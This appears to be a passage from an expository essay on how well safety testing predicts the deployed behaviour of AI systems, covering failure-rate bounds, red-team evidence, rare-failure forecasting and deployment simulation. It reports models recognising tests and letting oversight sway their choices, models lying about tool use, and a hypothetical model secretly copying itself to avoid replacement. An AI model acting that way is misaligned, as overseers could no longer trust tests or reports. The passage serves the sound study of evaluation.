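The result is a network of claims, and he accepts that some of them support one another in circles. He thinks a circle is harmful only if it leads to a contradiction or leaves the claims undetermined, and he thinks scientists correct such faults when they find them. This will not satisfy a sceptic who doubts the whole network at once, because corrections rely on other parts of it.

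### Drawing the settings at random

We don't need this comparison if we can sample the settings themselves. Suppose a health ministry is responsible for 500 villages. It draws 30 by lot and gives nets to half the households in each, also chosen by lot. If the nets reduce malaria in all 30, the zero-failure bound applies to villages, and the ministry can be 95 per cent confident that the nets would fail in fewer than 10 per cent of the 500. It doesn't need to know how the villages differ, because the lottery gave every village an equal chance of selection.

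When the aim is to generalise to other villages, a trial run in 30 villages has a sample size of 30, however many people live in each. A trial with 10,000 people in one village measures the effect there very precisely, but its sample size for this purpose is one.

People who compare computer programs can easily try them in another setting. Matteucci and Neumann (2026), in *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies*, ask how many settings such a comparison needs. They define a study's external validity as the probability that two independent repetitions of it, each with the same number of randomly drawn settings, would give results that differ by less than a chosen tolerance.

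The number of settings needed depends on the question. Someone may want to know whether one program always holds the same rank, or only whether the same programs come top. The researchers express each question as a *kernel*, a function that scores how similar two results are only in the respects relevant to the question. They then use the kernel to measure the distance between the results of the two repetitions.

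When the number of settings *n* is large, this distance provably shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving the tolerance requires about four times as many settings. Researchers can also use this relationship to estimate from a small preliminary study how large the full one should be.

One example is an earlier comparison of 32 encoders, which are methods of turning categories such as colours into numbers that a learning program can use. Each setting is a dataset. About 15 datasets were typically enough for two repetitions of the comparison to agree on which encoders came top, within a moderate tolerance, 95 per cent of the time.

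They also simulated a new study that adds ten datasets at a time and stops once it has at least the estimated number needed. After 20 datasets the estimate was 13, so the study stopped. Continuing to 30 or 40 would have changed the estimate only to 12. This is encouraging, but they tested the accuracy of their estimates on only one artificial set of results.

Repetitions of a study can agree closely even when the study has found out little. In a second example, which compares language models on parts of various tasks, some comparisons would agree almost perfectly at any sample size. This can happen when most models fail nearly everything, so they tie for last place whichever parts are drawn.

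Studies can also agree on an overall pattern that does not hold in every setting. If one encoder is best on 70 per cent of datasets, two large studies will both find this, but a company's single dataset may still be among the other 30 per cent.

The estimates apply to the pool the datasets came from. As Matteucci and Neumann acknowledge, extending them to new datasets requires the pool to be representative, and sampling at random from the pool can't make it representative. Public datasets are those that somebody was able and willing to share. A hospital with confidential records would have to ask how its records differ from the public datasets and whether those differences affect the encoders, or run the comparison on its own records.

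## How rare a failure can tests of an AI system rule out

A company that already runs a chatbot can draw its test prompts at random from the ones users send. How often each kind of input occurs in the tests (the *test distribution*) then matches how often it occurs in use (the *deployment distribution*). We assume for now that the match is perfect.

AI systems still handle far more prompts in use than in tests. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) imagine that one prompt in a hundred million makes a chatbot likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, but a deployment that receives ten billion would include about a hundred. After a million tests with no failures, the zero-failure bound is about 3 in a million, which would allow about 30,000 failures in ten billion uses.

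### The weight of a clean test

The zero-failure bound concerns a single failure rate, but developers often want to choose between two, for instance to decide whether a new model is really safer than the old one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a single-author preprint from July, calculates how much a clean test should affect that choice. Let *p*ᵤ be an elevated rate of harmful responses and *p*ₛ an acceptable one. The chance that *n* independent prompts all pass is (1 − *p*ᵤ)^*n* at the elevated rate and (1 − *p*ₛ)^*n* at the acceptable rate. Dividing the first by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*:

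[(1 − *p*ᵤ)/(1 − *p*ₛ)]^*n*.

By Bayes' theorem, we multiply the odds that the risk is elevated by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety.

Suppose the elevated rate is 1 per cent and the acceptable rate is 0.5 per cent. Each prompt that passes multiplies the odds that the system has the elevated rate by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. Halving the odds takes 138 prompts without a failure, and cutting them tenfold takes 458. A starting probability of 50 per cent would fall to 33 per cent after 138 prompts and to 9 per cent after 458. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for either test.

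If the elevated failure rate is 0.1 per cent and the acceptable rate is 0.05 per cent, a model with the elevated rate would pass all of the same 520 prompts about 59 per cent of the time, and a model with the acceptable rate about 77 per cent of the time. The ratio of these pass rates is 0.77, so a pass lowers a 50 per cent probability that the model has the elevated rate to only about 44 per cent.

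Kaur gives the number of clean prompts needed at several rates, always comparing an elevated rate with half that rate:

| Elevated rate | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

How far the odds must fall depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A regulator who starts at even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one needs the figures in the last column.

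Kaur takes 100,000 trials as the most that a developer can reasonably run. If the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even that many trials without a failure do not halve the odds that a model fails at that rate rather than at half of it. A model that fails at 1.4 in 100,000 would pass every trial 25 per cent of the time, and one that fails half as often would pass every trial 50 per cent of the time. The ceiling of 100,000 is a choice, and a developer who can automate a million trials lowers the limit tenfold, to about 1.4 in a million. Kaur does not claim to know which dangers are this rare.

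For the same data, the likelihood ratio can show weaker evidence of reliability than the zero-failure bound suggests. A clean run of 299 prompts rules out a 1 per cent failure rate with 95 per cent confidence. But a model that fails 0.5 per cent of the time would pass only about 22 per cent of such tests, so the clean run lowers the odds of a 1 per cent failure rate against a 0.5 per cent rate by a factor of about 4.5. The run is stronger evidence for a rate near zero than for a rate of 0.5 per cent.

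### One failure against a clean test

Kaur finds that whether a single failure counts for more than any number of passes depends on the failure rates being compared, although people tend to think it always does. With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, exactly one failure multiplies the odds of elevated risk by 1.54, while a clean test divides them by 1.3, so the failure is the stronger evidence. If the elevated rate is 1 in 10,000 and the lower rate is half that, one failure nearly doubles the odds and a clean test reduces them by less than 3 per cent.

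The two results are equally strong evidence when the elevated rate is about 1.3 in 1,000 for a test of 520 prompts, or about 7 in a million for a test of 100,000. Above the rate for a given test size, a clean test is the stronger evidence.

At a failure rate of 1 per cent, we would expect about five failures in 520 prompts, and at 0.5 per cent between two and three. A single failure is fewer than we would expect at either rate, so it favours the safer hypothesis. It cuts the odds of elevated risk about sevenfold, while a test with no failures cuts them about fourteenfold. With 520 prompts, a single failure would raise the odds of elevated risk only if the elevated rate were below about 2.7 in 1,000.

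All of this concerns how often a model fails. If the question is whether it can produce a certain dangerous output at all, one failure that others can reproduce is practically enough to show that it can. A test that finds no failures is almost no evidence that it can't, because a model that can produce the output but rarely does would probably pass too.

### What counts as a trial

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the rule for scoring a response as harmful stays fixed.

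Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. Statisticians make a rough correction by dividing the number of prompts by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the average number of prompts in a group and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts are worth about 153 independent ones. That is barely enough to halve the odds at a rate of 1 per cent.

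Sampling several responses to each prompt causes a similar difficulty. Kaur discusses the published figures for Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced at least one response more harmful than a standard refusal, a rate of about 1.2 per cent per prompt. Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response matters too, but nobody can calculate it because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

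The scoring rule determines what counts as a failure. A stricter judge who also counts borderline answers will find a higher failure rate, which a test of the same size can measure with a smaller relative error. This helps only if the borderline answers are worth preventing or provide evidence about serious failures.

A developer can also look for failures more skilfully. Suppose an expert who spends a week attacking a model would succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the attack fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. The same reduction would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a rate of 1 in 1,000. If the expert would instead succeed against 85 per cent of acceptable models, a failed attack lowers the odds by only a third. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, and real ones are hard to obtain. A developer can estimate the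 success rate against unsafe models by having the expert attack a model known to be unsafe, but few publish the result. The week also counts as one trial, however many prompts the expert types, because each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Counting failures ignores how close the model came to failing. A model that refuses a request once might refuse it every time, or might comply once in a hundred attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this difference to forecast failures before any have appeared. Their method works as follows:

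1. Draw test queries from the same distribution as the queries in use. For each one, estimate the *elicitation probability*, which is the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Turn each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Rank the queries by score. If there are 1,000, roughly one query in 1,000 should score as high as the top one, two in 1,000 as high as the second, and so on.
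4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use, and turn the score there back into a probability.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the fitted line passes through the first two rows of this table. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then adds 0.5 to the score, and the last two rows are the forecast:

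| One query in | Score at or above | Chance of a bad response to that query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

A developer who sampled one response to each of the 1,000 queries would probably see no failure. But the forecast is that a deployment of 100,000 queries will include a query that the model answers badly about one time in five.

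The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the part of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three distributions, whatever the distribution of the individual values. Jones and colleagues assume that it follows the Gumbel distribution, for which the line in step 4 becomes nearly straight at high scores. They chose it by analogy with the regular way in which language models improve with more training. The analogy offers some support for this choice but doesn't prove that the scores behave this way, so the method has to be judged by its results in trials.

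### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, all intended to get a model to give instructions. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of these queries and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, which is up to 900 times as many. They tested four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku from 2024.

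The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. For 900 test queries and 90,000 in use, it did so 86 per cent of the time. The typical error was still a factor of nearly 50, though most of the probabilities were tiny. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was typically wrong by a factor of more than 200.

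The simpler method underestimated the risk in 72 per cent of cases, and the straight line did so in 34 per cent. Even a perfect line would not give an upper limit, because the highest score among 100,000 random queries has about a 63 per cent chance of exceeding the level that one query in 100,000 reaches. A developer who wants that chance to be only 5 per cent would need to read the line at about one in 2 million, which raises the forecast in the example above from 19 to 42 per cent.

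Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate it without sampling thousands of responses, but a model could give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled up to 500 responses to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a keyword. They focused on cases where no test query had more than a 50 per cent chance of producing the keyword but a later query did. They correctly forecast this three times out of four.

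They also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, using up to 100,000 sets of instructions for its role. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when none of the tested instructions had made the bad choice the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

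Small probabilities can also add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response is 63 per cent. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, and their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20.

### What the straight line assumes

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots. They chose prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word. The method's forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one case, chosen because the error was large, a line fitted to 250 prompts underestimated the highest probability among the next 2,050 by a factor of about 60, even though the deployment was only about eight times as large as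 the test.

One of the method's two assumptions is that the line stays straight all the way to the deployment's size. Extreme value theory does not guarantee this. If the scores followed a bell curve, for example, their maximum would still approach a Gumbel distribution, but the line would bend slowly and the forecast would be too high. If high scores are more common than a straight line implies, the forecast is too low.

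The other assumption is that the test contains the kinds of query that will produce the highest scores in use. This can be false even when test queries and real queries follow the same distribution. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and specially optimised attacks made up 0.32 per cent of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, but a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Fitting the line to the ordinary prompts more accurately would not have helped, because those prompts give no information about attacks that work in another way.

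Random noise is a third source of error. When the line uses only the top ten scores, noise makes forecasts somewhat too high on average, which may be why the method overestimated the risk in most of the earlier experiments.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large mock deployment, and trained the model to reduce the forecast's error. In the password experiment, the squared error on new passwords fell by a factor of about 60, and the worst leaks became much less likely. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The training needs examples of the rare attacks, so it gives little reason to trust a forecast about attacks nobody has thought of.

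### Measuring rare responses directly

The first step of the forecast, estimating a small probability for each query, takes many samples. If a model responds harmfully to a query once in 10,000 times, 500 samples will usually contain no harmful response. Angell, Singhal and colleagues use *importance sampling* in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (April 2026) to make harmful responses more common in the sample. They then correct the estimate for this change.

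To estimate how often a model gives harmful responses, researchers can alter its internal activity to produce an unsafe version. They sample from that version and weight each response by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Suppose 200 of 500 responses from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original was 4,000 times less likely to give each of them. The estimate for the original is 200/500 ÷ 4,000, or 1 in 10,000. Researchers have matched estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The method requires access to the model's weights, and it can miss a type of harm that the unsafe version hardly ever produces.

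Testing one response per request can miss most of the harmful requests that a model will sometimes comply with. In their tests, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, complied with 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when it gave only its most likely response. When they drew 10,000 random samples per request, it complied at least once with 74 per cent of the requests.

The chance of a harmful response also depended heavily on how a request was worded. The researchers had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance of a harmful response from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent in the worst rewording.

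They then divided the 7,725 rewordings at random, using 30 per cent as a test and 70 per cent as a mock deployment. If a share *F* of the test queries has a harm probability no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds it is

1 − *F*^*n*.

With *F* = 0.99 and *n* = 100, for instance, the chance is 63 per cent. Angell and colleagues found that these predictions closely matched the results of the mock deployment.

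This is a weaker test of forecasting than it looks, because with 25 rewordings of each request and a random split, almost every request would have had some rewordings in the test. The experiment therefore shows that the method can predict new wordings of familiar requests. To find out whether it can predict new requests, the researchers would have to keep all 25 versions of some requests out of the test. The deployment was also only about 2.3 times as large as the test. Because the method uses the observed shares without fitting a tail, it can't usefully estimate a level of risk higher than any in the test, as the straight line is meant to.

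Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search for rare failures in stages. They keep the prompts with the worst responses, search near them for others at least as bad, and repeat. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, three stages reach behaviour that occurs for one prompt in 1,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced extremely long responses. But they built the prompts from randomly selected fragments of text, so they warn against treating the results as rates in actual use. The results are more useful for comparing models on the same prompts.

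### When to rely on a forecast

A developer can check a forecast of this kind before relying on it. With 100,000 past queries, she can fit the line to a random 1,000, compare it with the highest scores among the rest, and repeat this with many random splits. She should also try the top 20 and top 50 scores in place of the top ten. If the highest scores keep landing above the line, or the forecast changes a lot with the number of scores used, the line describes the tail poorly. Reading the highest-scoring queries also helps. If they all use the same trick, the line describes that trick and may be a poor guide to others.

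If the forecast passes, it is reasonable to extend it by about the same factor as the check covered, here from 100,000 queries to 10 million. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, twice as many as they tested, and nobody has shown that the line stays straight that far.

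Even the more modest step can miss rare dangers. A kind of query that occurs once in a million has about a 90 per cent chance of being absent from the 100,000, but should occur about ten times in 10 million. If it is absent and unusually dangerous, the forecast will be too low, and none of the checks will reveal the error. So a high forecast is a good reason to fix the model before release, but a low one is much weaker evidence that release is safe.

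After release, the developer can keep measuring elicitation probabilities on a sample of real queries, as Jones and colleagues suggest. One score above the line may be chance, but if several of the highest scores are well above it, the forecast has failed. This evidence may come too late if even one failure would be unacceptable, so the developer also needs safeguards that do not depend on the forecast.

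## What to infer when an AI system's use differs from its tests

Suppose a company tests a driverless car on 10,000 trips in places where it hardly ever snows, and the car makes no serious mistakes. If those trips were a random sample of the car's future trips, the zero-failure bound would put its failure rate below about 0.03 per cent. But the company then sells the car in a region where one trip in ten is snowy. If the car always fails in snow, it will fail on 10 per cent of its trips in that region, more than 300 times the bound. The arithmetic was correct, but the test trips were not a random sample of the trips the car went on to make.

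### Conditions that are rare in tests

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong a tester can be in this situation. The calculation uses four quantities:

- *ε* is the share of test inputs that meet the condition which triggers the harm, here the share of test trips in snow;
- *δ* is the share of inputs in use that meet it;
- *m* is the number of tests, drawn independently from the test distribution;
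- *L* is how much worse the average outcome is when the condition is present, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The tester sees only how the system responds to the test inputs, and uses this to estimate the average harm in use. Whatever method the tester chooses, the worst-case expected error is at least

(*δL*/4)(1 − *ε*)^*m*.

To see why, imagine two cars that drive identically except in snow, which only one of them can handle. Their average harm in use differs by *δL*. The chance that no test trip has snow is (1 − *ε*)^*m*, and then both cars produce the same test record, so the tester has to give the same estimate for both. Even an estimate halfway between the two true values is wrong by *δL*/2 for each car. (The divisor is 4 because Srivastava's general method of proof gives away another factor of two.)

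If one test trip in 100,000 is snowy, then *ε* = 0.00001, and there is about a 90 per cent chance that 10,000 test trips include no snow. With *δ* = 0.1 and *L* = 1, the bound is 0.025 × 0.905, or about 0.023. So for at least one of the two cars, the tester's estimate of the failure rate will be wrong by an average of at least about 2.3 percentage points. In Srivastava's own example, the driver meets snow on nearly every trip, so *δ* is close to 1 and the bound is about 0.23.

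The company would need about 300,000 trips of the same kind to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one in snow. It would do better to drive somewhere snowy on purpose. If it also finds out how often its customers drive in snow, it can reweight the results for the new region.

The bound therefore matters most when nobody has thought of the triggering condition, which for a chatbot might be an odd combination of topic, language and tools. Srivastava shows that choosing test inputs cleverly does not help if the tester has no clue where the trigger is. With the same *ε*, 10,000 chosen inputs still have at most a 10 per cent chance of including it.

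These results describe the worst case, and Srivastava does not claim that ordinary trained models are like this. A real car that fails in snow would probably also drive badly in sleet or heavy rain, so the tests would contain some warning.

### Models that recognise tests

The triggering condition could also be that an input looks like real use. If a model misbehaves only when its input does not look like a test, *ε* is close to 0 and *δ* is close to 1, and running more tests of the same kind hardly helps to detect the misbehaviour. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*.

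Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured it in GPT-5.2, a model that OpenAI released in December 2025. They compared real ChatGPT conversations with alignment tests, which check whether a model deceives, sabotages or cheats, and with capability tests in coding and mathematics:

| | Real conversations | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
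|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | about 100% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–27% | 0% |
| Reasoning considers how it is overseen or scored | 0.12% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

For the first row, the researchers gave a finished conversation to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether it was a test. This measures what the model can work out when asked rather than what it noticed at the time. The giveaways were often crude, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py. For the other two rows, a monitoring model read GPT-5.2's written reasoning.

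The 27 per cent comes almost entirely from one test, about sabotaging a safety evaluation, which supplied more than half of the samples in its group. References to being tested appeared in 44 per cent of GPT-5.2's samples from that test, but in none from several of the other alignment tests. A developer could therefore reduce the problem by rewriting or dropping the tests that are easiest to recognise as tests.

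A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. The monitoring model also rated, from 0 to 100, how much thoughts about oversight influenced GPT-5.2's decisions. The ratings averaged 51 and 73 in the two groups of alignment tests and less than 0.1 in real conversations. These ratings are one model's interpretation of another's reasoning, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only the cues and compares the behaviour, but they make it hard to assume that the cues don't affect the model's decisions.

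If an AI system behaves differently when a situation looks like a test, its tests are a biased sample of its behaviour, like a poll that only one party's supporters answer.

### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation*, published in June 2026, tries to solve both problems by taking the test inputs from real use. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying details.
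2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and use an AI grader to count the known kinds. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

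The replays contain few signs of a test because real users wrote the messages. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of the replays as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations.

Williams and his colleagues tried the method on the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve models, so the results apply most directly to the kind of traffic that remained.

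The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. They publicly registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, which the published results use. The model had been released by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so they could not have fitted the forecasts to the outcomes. The team later corrected two errors in the comparison figures, and both corrections made the method look worse. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

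### How good the forecasts were

The researchers compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already used this set in deciding whether to release a model. The researchers looked at cases where the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92 per cent), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54 per cent).

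The 13 cases come from all three releases and cover only disallowed content, because Challenging Prompts does not test for the other behaviours. Three of its six misses concerned extremist content, where neither the old nor the new model failed on any prompt, so it gave no prediction. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. This second comparison is closer to a developer's position, since nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot.

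OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the typical (median) error as a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. Some errors were much larger, as these figures for GPT-5.4 show:

| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
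| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

*Calculator hacking* is when an AI system uses the web browser to do a calculation but behaves as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would almost disappear, but it became three times as common.

For 11 of the 20 behaviours, the simulation was closer than a forecast that assumed every rate would stay the same, but it was no better on the overall score that the researchers had registered. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 behaviours, and the simulation was closer for eight of those. So it was most useful when rates had changed, which is also when a developer most needs a forecast.

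To find the source of the errors, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. The users' messages were the same, so any difference from its real behaviour had to come from the simulation or from chance. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Engineers can probably improve the simulation. But people used these four models in much the same way, and a release that changed how they used ChatGPT could produce larger errors.

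The search for new misbehaviour had one success, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers found that their audit would have caught it before release, but they call this limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour.

### Public conversations and simulated tools

Outside researchers cannot see ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users had talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to publication. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using the WildChat replays to predict which of two models would do better on some behaviour gave the right answer 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

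Replays of conversations two or three years old can work better than one might expect. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that WildChat replays even showed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the right rate. The old models had not behaved this way, but a replay can reveal new behaviour because the new model writes the reply.

WildChat did much worse where use has changed most. Six of the behaviours are closely connected with *agents*, systems that use tools to carry out longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll found that the errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two messages from the user, and in 3 per cent the user only said hello. Such conversations show little about how a model behaves halfway through a long programming task.

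Agents are also harder to replay. Their next step depends on files and websites that may have changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the very damage that the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI's researchers had another model imitate the tools instead. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and gave the imitator

- the original run, including any errors the tools had produced;
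- a copy of the code as it stood at the time;
- a database of past tool responses;
- read-only access to network services.

A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time when the imitator didn't have this help and 49.5 per cent of the time when it did, which is about what guessing would produce.

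So GPT-5.4 could no longer tell the difference, though a more capable model might. The experiment also tested only how realistic the simulated tools were. The researchers used them to forecast how often GPT-5.5 would misbehave as an agent, but did not report how those forecasts compared with its behaviour in use.

### What a replay leaves out

Replaying old conversations with a new model tests it only on requests that people made to the old one. Suppose the new model is the first that can run a firm's accounts unattended. Nobody asked the old model to do this, so even a larger sample of old conversations won't include it. The forecast for this use would be an extrapolation, however accurate the method has been for ordinary chat.

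Tests can also miss rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Deliberate attacks by experts and forecasts based on extreme values might help with some rarer failures.

The method also replays only one reply at a time, so it can miss harm that builds up over a long exchange. Some graders need to read the model's reasoning to detect deception, so they would miss it if a future model's reasoning no longer revealed what the model was doing.

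### "As safe as the last model"

Developers increasingly present their evidence as a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that aircraft and nuclear engineers can start from a detailed specification and work through the ways each part might fail. Large language models have no such specification, and developers discover many of their abilities only after training them. Safety cases for AI therefore rely more on induction, and often on comparison with an existing system.

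A simple argument of this kind would be:

1. The previous model has been acceptably safe in use.
2. The new model does at least as well on the same safety benchmarks.
3. Therefore the new model will be acceptably safe in use.

The conclusion follows only if the benchmarks reflect behaviour in use equally well for both models and people use the new model in much the same way as the old one. The new model must also have no new abilities that could cause harm the benchmarks do not cover.

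OpenAI's figures show that the premise about benchmarks can be false. Neither GPT-5.2 nor GPT-5.4 produced any extremist content on Challenging Prompts, but in use the rate rose from 0.8 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. The 0.8 figure rests on only a couple of cases, so the size of the increase is uncertain. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, failures on the prompts about sexual content fell from 6.6 to 3.9 per cent, while the rate in use rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000.

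Showing that a new system is no worse than the existing one may not mean much, because the existing system was often never formally certified, as Lee and colleagues point out. Small losses can also accumulate. If the benchmarks can't detect a 10 per cent increase in failures and each of ten successive models is 10 per cent worse than the last, the tenth fails about 2.6 times as often as the original. Comparing every new model with the same fixed standard would reveal the accumulated loss.

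The company that makes the safety case may not control the system. Many products run on a model that another firm maintains and can update without notice. After an update, the earlier test results are for a model that customers no longer use.

Test results can still support a modest claim about use that closely resembles the tests. If a bank replaces a chatbot with a slightly newer one, keeps the same tools and customers, and gets similar results when it replays recent conversations, it has good reason to expect similar behaviour next month. The bank has much less reason to expect this if it also lets the new chatbot move money.

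### Questionnaires as evidence of conduct

Some benchmarks describe a situation to a language model and ask what it would do. One tells the model that it is a babysitter and gives it an easy choice between two actions: keeping the child safe and entertained, or exposing the child to something potentially lethal.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that good answers tell us little about what an agent would do. Psychologists who use a questionnaire to measure how outgoing people are have to show that people with high scores really do behave in a more outgoing way. This is called *construct validity*. In the same way, anyone who treats a model's answers as evidence of its conduct is making two assumptions:

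- The answers match what the model does as an agent, when software called a *scaffold* connects it to tools and feeds it information. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call this scaffold-generalization.
- Its behaviour in some real situations carries over to the other situations that matter. They call this situation-generalization.

They illustrate the first assumption with a model that is about to be replaced. In the questionnaire, the model is told that it has read an email about its retirement and could secretly copy itself, and it must say whether it would. A real agent would receive a stream of office messages about lunch, a fire safety policy and the release of a new model version. Nothing would tell it that it could copy itself. It would have to work out what the release meant and then act through its tools, possibly over many steps, whereas the questionnaire requires only a yes or a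 no.

The answer is also the model's prediction about itself, which may be wrong or insincere. Khosrowi's villagers might have said whatever they thought would get them a free mosquito net, and developers train models to give acceptable answers.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that their evidence is preliminary and that the question is open. Researchers could settle it by giving several models the questionnaire, putting agents based on the same models into realistic versions of the same situations, and checking whether the answers predict the actions. Until someone does this for a given questionnaire, I would treat an alarming answer as a reason to investigate and a reassuring one as very weak evidence that the model will act well. A questionnaire can still measure other things well, such as whether a model can predict what people will consider wrong.

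### Whether good behaviour so far says anything about more capable systems

Today's AI models help most users most of the time. People disagree sharply about whether this record supports any claim about far more capable systems.

Those who think an AI system's test record supports very little about its behaviour in use compare it with the record of a fraudulent investment fund. For many years Bernard Madoff's clients could withdraw their money with a steady profit, but in December 2008 it came out that he had been paying them with other clients' deposits. Every payment had been as consistent with fraud as with good investing, so another year of payments would not have helped anyone tell which it was. Clients needed other knowledge for that, such as how hard it is to make steady profits in a falling market.

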